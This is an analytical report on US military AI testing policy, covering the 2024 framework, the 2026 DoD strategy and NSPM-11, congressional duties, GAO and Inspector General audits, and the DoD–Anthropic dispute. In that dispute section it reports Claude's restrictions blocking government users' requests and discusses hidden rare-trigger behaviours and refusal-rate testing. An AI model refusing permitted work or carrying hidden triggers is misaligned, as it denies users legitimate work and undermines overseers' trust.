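The UN decision does not replace the Declaration, because it concerns only autonomous weapons and the new instrument will not include the Declaration's measures on other military AI. The decision also creates no testing duties yet, and may not do so before 2028, if at all. Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States could block any text that went further than it wanted. The Declaration shows what language on testing the US government was willing to support in 2023, but the government's refusal to sign at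 A Coruña suggests that it might now accept less.

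## Presidential orders, waivers and contracts

In October 2024 the White House issued a framework that required US agencies to follow the Political Declaration whenever they used AI in military contexts, which gave the Declaration more force in the United States than anywhere else. The framework also set its own testing requirements. President Trump cancelled it about 19 months later, in June 2026, and did not need Congress's consent.

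### National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that the memorandum called for a separate framework, which a National Security Council committee released at the same time. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained most of the detailed rules. It applied to AI in national security systems, such as the computer systems agencies use for intelligence and military command.

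The framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. One ban in effect required testing, because agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with "rigorous testing and assurance" throughout the system's life cycle and oversight by trained staff.

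Other uses were legal but "high-impact", meaning that an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, such as risks to safety or privacy. Agencies had to presume that some uses, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, were high-impact. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

From April 2025 agencies had to follow a set of minimum practices before using high-impact AI. The main ones on testing were:

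- Assess the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data. An agency that could not see a vendor's training data had to obtain a description of it.
- Test the system "sufficiently in a realistic context".
- Arrange an evaluation by reviewers who were not directly involved in developing the system, "to the extent practicable".
- Keep monitoring and testing the system in use.

If the test did not confirm that the system would work and that its risks were under control, the agency "should not use the AI system". But the framework left each agency to decide what counted as sufficient. Suppose software screens a million visa applicants, 100 of whom are terrorists, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 innocent people. The framework required a test that would reveal this error rate but set no limit on it.

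An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the President's national security adviser within three days. DoD and ODNI also had to publish the number of waivers every year.

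These conditions made it hard to waive a test quietly. A weakness was that the Chief AI Officer, who could excuse a project from testing, was also responsible for removing barriers to the use of AI and so had a reason to want the project in service.

### DoD's January 2026 strategy

Memorandum 25 was still in force when Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for DoD on 9 January 2026. The strategy aims to make the department an "AI-first" force, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

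Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for DoD to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. That leaves little time for testing. Showing that a language model fails less than 1% of the time on one kind of task can take almost 600 hours of expert checking, or almost four weeks for four experts working full time. They would meet the deadline only if the model passed the first time and DoD wanted it for only one kind of task. Vendors could give testers more time by providing access before the public release.

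The strategy's best-known passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth wrote that DoD must "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, authorisations to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Read literally, this could help testers by removing obstacles such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that test policies are themselves obstacles. The second reading fits the rest of the passage better, because Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

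The strategy also changes what officials must measure by requiring the CDAO to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. DoD will choose which projects to fund mainly by their usage and mission impact. A system that makes too many mistakes might score badly on mission impact, but the strategy does not call for a separate measure of errors. Project managers therefore have a clearer incentive to deploy quickly than to test thoroughly.

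Under the heading of "Responsible AI", Hegseth barred DoD from using models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models free from vendor usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications. This meaning of "Responsible AI" is very different from the one in DoD's five ethical principles. Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

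Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" and made them another primary criterion for buying models. There is no equivalent deadline for benchmarks on reliability or resistance to attack.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing, sets it up.

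Most of DoD's AI testing rules could be waived because they are "non-statutory", meaning that they come from the department and not from Congress. The table gives the most likely reading of the board's powers.

| Duty | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a test dataset that developers have never seen | DoD's 2024 testing manual | Yes |
| Verify that AI meets its benchmarks before deployment | DoD's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software | Probably |
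| Obtain an authorisation to operate | DoD Instruction 8510.01 | Probably, but federal law separately requires agencies to secure their information systems |
| Get senior approval for an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear. The rule is not statutory, but the directive gives the power to waive it to the Deputy Secretary |
| Notify Congress of a waiver of that approval | Defense authorization act for 2026 | No |
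| Complete initial operational testing before a major weapon goes beyond low-rate production | Section 4171 of Title 10, as it stood in December 2024 | No |

If a supplier offered a new model for the convoy's vehicle-warning system, the board could waive the independent test dataset, leaving the Army to rely on the supplier's own figures. Section 4171 would still apply if the system were part of a new armoured vehicle in a major weapon programme. But an update to drones that soldiers already use involves no decision about production, so Section 4171 would not stop the Army from installing an untested model. The statute is therefore least useful for software updates, which the 30-day target is meant to speed up.

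The strategy does not set an expiry date for the board's waivers or require the board to give written reasons, report to anyone outside DoD or publish how many it grants. The 2024 framework had all of these safeguards. Until June 2026, the framework also limited the board indirectly, because a body inside DoD presumably could not waive a presidential requirement.

### NSPM-11

Trump removed that limit on 5 June 2026 by signing National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The White House arranged the new policy under four "pillars":

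- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should generally adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and develop their own where security or the mission makes that necessary.
- Assurance: they must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with "rigorous" measures that include testing. They must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
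- Accountability: they must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for following the law.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

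The deadlines matter more for testing than the pillars do. By 3 September, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. By the same date, DoD had to update Directive 3000.09, and officials had to produce a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range if Congress funded it. By 3 October, NSA (acting for DoD) and the DNI had to send the White House standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. Agencies also had until then to write a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with baseline security practices.

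It is unclear how many of these documents agencies have finished. The testing methods may be classified, and officials need to publish them only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public version would not prove that they missed the deadline. One testing rule that DoD has issued since June, its September instruction on AI-assisted software, covers only part of what NSPM-11 calls for.

### The 2024 and 2026 testing provisions compared

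| Subject | Framework, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | High-impact uses and decisions about federal staff | All AI that national security agencies adopt |
| Testing before use | Required, in a realistic context | "Rigorous" testing required, but with no stated point in the life cycle |
| A failed test | The agency should not use the system | No stated consequence |
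| Independent evaluation | Required where practicable | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Agency must assess its quality or obtain a description | Not mentioned |
| Testing in use | Regular monitoring and testing, with periodic human reviews | Systems must be "controllable", which includes being possible to monitor. No schedule |
| Attacks and failures | Agency should document how the system might fail | Agencies must write baseline security practices and research robustness |
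| Common test methods | Left largely to agencies | NSA and the DNI must write them |
| Waiving a test | Up to a year at a time, with reasons and reports | No procedure |

NSPM-11 covers more AI than the 2024 framework did but gives project teams fewer specific instructions. Under the framework, an auditor could check whether a team had tested a high-impact system in realistic conditions before using it and whether it had been independently evaluated, whereas NSPM-11 would require the auditor to decide whether the team's measures were "rigorous" enough.

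The new memorandum could still lead to stronger testing than the old one. The framework never required agencies to use the same methods, so two agencies could test similar software in incompatible ways. If agencies have to use the NSA and DNI methods, and those methods include minimum scores, they would supply the measurable standard that most DoD rules lack. If the methods are only a list of techniques, NSPM-11 will have replaced a fairly clear duty to test before use with a vaguer one.

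Cancelling the framework also ended its list of banned uses, which included using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing. NSPM-11 has no equivalent ban for casualty estimates. The law of war and DoD's own rules still apply to a strike that relies on such an estimate.

### Duties that come from Congress

Congress can write a testing duty that neither a president nor the Barrier Removal Board can cancel. So far it has mostly required DoD to write policies and submit reports. The main provisions in the last two defence authorization acts are:

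- Fiscal year 2025, Section 1066, and fiscal year 2026, Section 1061: DoD must report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons and on waivers of their senior review.
- Fiscal year 2026, Section 1512: DoD must adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, covering threats such as tampering with models and prompt injection, and including standards for testing and monitoring.
- Fiscal year 2026, Section 1513: DoD must develop a security framework for companies that supply it with AI, and apply the framework through its contracts.
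- Fiscal year 2026, Section 1533: DoD must set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so.

Sections 1512 and 1533 may be the most useful of these provisions, because they require DoD by law to have some policy on testing AI, whoever is Secretary. But DoD writes the policy, so the board might be able to waive a particular test in it.

The act for fiscal year 2027 could go further, since the Senate committee's bill would write the review of autonomous weapons into law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress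 and the Pentagon, which may make lawmakers more willing to put requirements into law.

### Contracts as a way to enforce testing

A contract can supply all four parts of an enforceable testing requirement for a single system. Suppose the Army's contract for the convoy system says that, before the Army accepts any new version of the model, Army testers will run it on images the company has never seen, and the model must find at least 90% of ordinary vehicles and 75% of disguised ones. This clause names a tester independent of the company, sets the pass mark in advance, and lets the Army refuse a version that fails and withhold payment.

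The Army can also agree to drop the clause if it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders would probably never know, because the results and often the contract are not public. The clause protects the Army better than anyone else, because civilians whom the system endangers are not parties to the contract.

Testers need access to the system as well as a pass mark. The contract might require the company to describe its training data, allow red-teaming, label each version and give notice before any change. NSPM-11 should help with notice, since the government must know about a material change before it can approve it, and it could test the new version at that point. The January strategy requires suppliers' systems to have open, documented interfaces so that another company can replace a component. Such interfaces would also help an independent tester connect equipment and examine one component at a time.

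One of the strategy's data rules could weaken testing. The CDAO can order the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines. If a developer obtained the independent test dataset this way, the dataset would no longer be a fair test of that developer's model. A contract could prevent this by barring the developer from seeing the dataset.

NSPM-11 also has a contract rule with a much larger penalty. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policy. Crowell & Moring listed this rule among the main points for its clients. An agency can keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Unlike the Barrier Removal Board's waivers of tests,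 these exceptions have a time limit and must be reported outside the agency.

#### "Any lawful use" and vendors' limits

AI companies usually set limits on what customers may do with their models. In January 2026 Hegseth gave DoD 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, the vendor cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

The "any lawful use" clause permits uses without addressing whether the model is good at them. Using a language model to choose targets for a drone may be lawful even if the model is bad at it. DoD's "reliable" principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them, while the clause covers thousands of uses that neither DoD nor the vendor has tested. The clause is compatible with the principle only if someone at DoD tests the model for each important use before relying on it.

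A vendor's limits can partly fill that gap, since the company may know where its model fails. But they are a poor substitute for testing, because a company might set a limit for ethical, commercial or political reasons unrelated to performance, and can lift it without new evidence that the model has improved.

### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

The most prominent conflict over such limits involves Anthropic, which makes Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

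In autumn 2025 DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which DoD could use to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two separate laws.

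#### What each side argued

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. Anthropic also argued that AI could be used for surveillance in ways that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

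DoD argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told DoD before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

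Some of DoD's fears concerned facts that testers and engineers could check. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. The limits on DoD's use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts. DoD and outside cloud providers tested new Claude models without Anthropic's supervision before DoD approved them for operations. The court noted that DoD's file contained no explanation of why this testing would fail to catch drift or hidden biases.

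Testing could address part of DoD's concern about refusals. To get evidence that Claude would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, DoD could run 2,995 typical requests and check whether the model answered them all. This would not rule out a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, but DoD conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The remaining disagreement was therefore about whether DoD could trust the company.

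#### The court rulings

On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But the appeals court in Washington, which had exclusive authority over the designation under the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend that designation during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how DoD obtains vital AI during a war.

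On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The judge pointed out that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. DoD was still free to choose another vendor.

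On 25 September the appeals court ruled for DoD by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require a bad motive. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One instance involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the national security version. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

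In response to evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, the majority said that the company shapes each new version through training and that DoD cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for subversive and deceptive acts and that an open and honest restriction in a contract was not sabotage. She also argued that, under the ruling, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

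The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. DoD can therefore continue to exclude Claude even though the first designation was unlawful. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September decision leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the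 executive since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, which would have required testing it for a specific weapon and mission. A contract could have let DoD decide which lawful uses to pursue while requiring an independent test before each high-risk use. Anthropic would have had no veto, but its claim about reliability could have been tested. Such a clause would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic might worry more about a model that does surveillance very well than about one that fails at it.

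### Is it worth waiting for the test?

People can die while the armed forces wait for a useful system. Suppose a vehicle detector would save two lives a month, and testing it takes three months. The test costs six lives. Now suppose the detector might have a hidden flaw that would cost 40 lives before anyone noticed, and that the test would certainly find it. If p is the probability of such a flaw, testing saves more lives than it costs when:

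40p > 6, or p > 15%

If the flaw is less likely than that, the Army should field the detector immediately. So Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment could be right for some systems and wrong for others. But the Army needs to estimate p, and much of the evidence for that comes from testing this system or similar ones. An official who waives the test because the flaw seems unlikely may have little basis for thinking so.

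The numbers also depend on how long the test takes and how many people a flaw would endanger, and DoD can change both. The 2024 framework encouraged agencies to finish testing through pilots and limited releases. If one convoy in ten used the detector during the test, the Army would get some of the benefit early, and a flaw would endanger far fewer people. DoD could also shorten the test by paying for more testers, but that would be difficult after the cuts to its operational test office.

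Another argument for speed is that the law already limits what the armed forces can do. On this reasoning, NSPM-11 does not list banned uses but makes commanders responsible for following the Constitution and existing law. But commanders need test results to follow some of those laws. Under the law of war, a commander must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack might be lawful if the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a military one, but might be unlawful if it mistakes one in 20. A commander who does not know the error rate cannot judge the expected harm properly.

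Supporters of fixed testing duties say that officials' judgement about whether to test is least reliable under pressure, when it is most needed. An official who must deliver a system within 30 days has an obvious reason to believe that it works. A duty that the official cannot waive removes the temptation to skip the test. It also helps careful companies, because rivals can't win contracts by skipping it.

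The best objection is that fixed rules go out of date. DoD's 2024 manual did not cover generative AI, and if Congress had based a law on it, that law might now require tests that suit image classifiers but not agents. A rigid rule could also delay an urgent repair, since soldiers may need a corrected model the same night if an enemy finds a way to blind the convoy's detector.

Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing the duty to test into law and leaving the methods to experts. A statute might require an independent test before DoD uses high-risk AI, let testers update the pass marks, and allow an emergency waiver that expires after 30 days unless the system has passed by then. The Army could still give soldiers the repair overnight, but could keep using it after 30 days only if it had passed the test.

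## What audits and operations show about compliance

Most of DoD's test results are secret, so public evidence about whether projects follow its AI policies comes mainly from two auditors, GAO and DoD's Inspector General. They have mostly examined plans, offices and staffing, and neither appears to have published a measurement of how well any DoD AI system works.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

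On 14 October 2026 GAO published its most detailed review of Responsible AI in DoD, after two years of work. GAO interviewed officials, read DoD's records and surveyed ten components. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the review at length, lists the ten components as DoD's five armed services, two combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency).

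Each component answered questions about one use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, as well as tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The news site EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the fullest account of the answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in using the system in operations? | Six yes, four no |
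| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does the component's guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had taken this step |
| Does it set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven had taken this step |

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so the answers cannot show the effect of the January 2026 strategy.

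The answer about requirements matters most for testing. In the bridge classifier example, a written requirement turned the word "reliable" into an error rate. Four of the ten real cases apparently had no such requirement.

Those four teams may not have broken a rule, because the May 2021 memorandum covers only "applicable" requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told Eisner that the document was "a memo", not a department instruction, although DoD had signalled that components should implement it. The teams may also have had useful requirements without connecting them to the tenets. For example, a contract that requires a detector to find 90% of vehicles supports the "reliable" principle even if its writer did not know of the principle.

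The three "don't know" answers about monitoring could also mean that nobody had planned any, or that another office had. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. But monitoring is best planned early, because a system built without logs is hard to monitor later.

The four offices that had not identified risks are probably a greater concern than the six that had. Every system that recognises targets or supports decisions can fail, and a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them. The survey results don't show what kinds of system those four offices were building, so one or two of them may have had an unusually safe project.

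Some components also reported obstacles. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where teams working on secret systems keep their data. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team using such a model could complete every worksheet honestly and still lack the information testers most need.

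### How far the answers can be trusted

GAO described its sample as nongeneralizable, meaning that its percentages cannot be applied to the rest of the department. Ten cases would be too few even if GAO had drawn them at random. If three projects in a random sample of ten were unsure about monitoring, the 95% confidence interval for all projects would run from about 7% to 65%, or from about 25 to about 250 of the 378 use cases.

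The answers also came from officials involved in the projects, and EconoTimes describes no independent check of the systems. Officials usually want their projects to look well run, so unflattering answers, such as admitting a gap in the requirements, are more credible than flattering ones. An official who says "yes" to continuous monitoring might mean an automatic alert that a specialist investigates within the hour, or a plan to look at some outputs every few months.

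Ten cases are still enough to test DoD's claim, made since 2020, that its principles apply to all of its AI. In the summer of 2025, four years after the memorandum, several large components each had at least one project whose requirements, by an official's own account, did not reflect the tenets. The policy was therefore not reaching every project, but these cases don't show whether the exceptions are common or whether any of the ten systems is unreliable.

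A stronger audit would select use cases at random and ask each team for its pass mark, test report and recent monitoring records. The auditors could then count how many teams had a pass mark, how many systems had met it, and how many had got worse since. They would first need a complete list of use cases, but CDAO officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher than 378 and that they were still seeking information.

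### The council, the vacancies and the unfinished tasks

The 2021 memorandum set up the Responsible AI Working Council to coordinate the components, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk.

According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap in council meetings, they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 Pathway. The Air Force, which was building its own governance system, found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

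The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), another blog post about the review, notes that GAO did not identify which seven posts were vacant. It would help to know, since lacking a systems engineer would affect testing differently from lacking a programme manager.

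The division has three staff for 378 reported use cases, or 126 each. If all ten posts were filled, there would be about 38 each. The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because the components, not the division, are responsible for individual systems. But officials surveyed said more access to people who understood the guidelines would help them, so the components seem to lack enough expertise of their own.

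The Pathway's tasks are behind schedule as well. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after DoD published them. Bureaucracy Times compared this with the targets in DoD's own management plan:

| Target date | Planned share complete | Tasks out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2024 (September 2024) | 56% | 36 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025) | 76% | 49 |
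| End of fiscal year 2026 (September 2026) | 84% | 54 |
| Actual position in April 2026 | 55% | 35 |

In April 2026, DoD was still one task short of its September 2024 target. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about five months.

A count of tasks is a crude measure because it gives the same weight to appointing a representative as to building a test tool. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. DoD could complete all 64 tasks without knowing whether its systems had become more reliable.

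Hegseth has argued that DoD's "staffing and committee cycles" are too slow for a race in military AI. He has a point about committees, since a project can do excellent tests without a council meeting. But the gap in meetings does not seem to have saved the components much time. If the Air Force could not find out how the Navy had solved a problem, it probably had to solve the problem itself. GAO's case for Responsible AI is also partly about speed, since troops will adopt a system more quickly if they have reason to trust it.

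GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed with both recommendations in an email. Eisner reports that neither change was in place on 22 October, but only eight days had passed. DoD did not answer NPR's question about when it would make the changes. Given what officials said about the vacancies, DoD seems unlikely to meet the staffing needs soon, although it could lend the division staff from elsewhere or train people in the components.

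If DoD fully carried out both recommendations, its components would have more help and better coordination, but no project would have a new duty to set a pass mark or monitor its outputs.

### Earlier GAO recommendations

In 2022, GAO reported on DoD's AI strategies and inventory, and in 2023 on the department's AI workforce and its guidance for buying AI. GAO's April 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, covers DoD and three civilian agencies.

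| Report | Main problem | Recommendations for DoD | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Incomplete strategies, inventory and division of responsibilities | 7 | Six implemented, one open |
| June 2023 | No department-wide guidance on buying AI | 4 | One partly addressed, three open |
| December 2023 | DoD cannot fully identify its AI workforce | 3 | One partly addressed, two open |
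| April 2026 | Officials do not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases | 1 | DoD agreed |
| October 2026 | No charter for the council; vacant posts | 2 | Both open; DoD agreed |

DoD has carried out six of the 17 recommendations, and all six came from the 2022 report. Two of the 17 are only weeks old, so the fairer figure is six of the 14 that GAO made before 2026. GAO last updated some of its notes in 2025, so DoD may have made progress since then.

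The six recommendations that DoD completed called for documents: fuller strategies, a procedure for reviewing them, performance indicators, common terms and two roadmaps. GAO closes a recommendation when DoD has met its intent, which may not require solving the original problem. In 2022, for example, GAO found that DoD's AI inventory left out classified activities, and recommended a roadmap for completing it. DoD later gave the White House budget office a plan that included such a roadmap, and GAO closed the recommendation. Four years after the report, officials still thought their count of AI activities was too low.

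GAO also recommended a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DoD produced the roadmap while merging parts of the platform into another system, then stopped supporting the platform. GAO still counts the recommendation as implemented because DoD had adopted alternatives meant to serve the same purpose. That is reasonable, but it shows why the number of closed recommendations is a poor guide to how well DoD manages its AI.

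The GAO recommendation still open from 2022 is that DoD define each component's responsibilities. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish the necessary documents by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. The delay affects testing because a component can more easily leave a test to someone else if nobody has written down who is responsible for it.

#### Guidance on buying AI

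For its June 2023 report, GAO asked 13 companies how they bought AI successfully. They stressed intellectual property and data rights, among other things. Contract terms on these rights can determine whether DoD's testers may examine a supplier's model or find out what data it was trained on. DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own.

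GAO recommended that DoD write its guidance first and that the three military departments then write their own. All agreed, and each department has been waiting for the CDAO. In early 2025 the Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and some of its commands had already started drafting policies. The Air Force had aimed to finish its guidance by January 2026. By May 2025 the CDAO had a draft "decision aid" under internal review. In GAO's survey that summer, the Air Force complained about opaque commercial models, a kind of problem that better contract terms could prevent.

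The April 2026 report examined 13 purchases, four of them by DoD, and 44 related contracts and agreements. The agencies did not systematically record lessons from such purchases, so one Army office might never learn that another had persuaded a supplier to accept an independent test before each update. DoD agreed to change its policy to require officials to collect these lessons.

#### Identifying the AI workforce

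In December 2023 GAO found that DoD could not identify its AI workforce or the posts that needed AI skills. DoD therefore could not forecast how many specialists it would need, and presumably could not tell whether it had enough people who knew how to test a model.

DoD partly agreed with the three recommendations. It planned to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to finish the remaining work on identifying the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. The workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026, which is one reason GAO has suggested that Congress act.

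### The Inspector General's reports

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was meant to assess how well the CDAO made AI policy and how well it bought and developed AI. The evaluators found so many gaps on the policy side that they dropped the second part, so the report covers no AI products.

The CDAO's founding directive was due on 1 June 2022. Two years later it was still a draft, as was an accompanying instruction on AI. Officials said the delay arose because they had to consult offices across the department and the office that publishes policy was short of staff. Officials at the CDAO and the office of DoD's Chief Information Officer said the lack of policy had caused confusion about what the CDAO was supposed to do.

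The Inspector General made two recommendations. DoD met the first by completing a plan to implement its 2023 AI strategy. The second was to approve the directive and the instruction. DoD issued the CDAO's charter in November 2024, almost two and a half years late, but in June 2026 the Inspector General still listed the evaluation among its reports with open recommendations.

Another audit examined Advana, a platform the CDAO's office runs to collect data from 437 DoD systems for analysis. MeriTalk reports that the Inspector General found the office had failed to put in place several already mandatory controls on the connections between Advana and those systems, which created operational and security risks. Advana is a data platform, so this is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that making a rule compulsory does not ensure that an office follows it, even one that helps write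 the department's AI policy.

On 29 June 2026 the DoD Inspector General began checking what DoD had done about its open recommendations on AI. The announcement, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists five earlier reports, of which two concern quantum technology and two others are classified. One of the classified reports, a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven into its work, is potentially the most relevant to testing because Maven helps to find targets. It is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

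### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven was an image-recognition project in 2017. By 2026 the name also covered the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones, sensors and intelligence reports and shortens the time it takes to find and strike targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

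During the war a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. DoD had not released its own findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His claim not to know is plausible, because the court in California found that Anthropic could not see what DoD asked its models.

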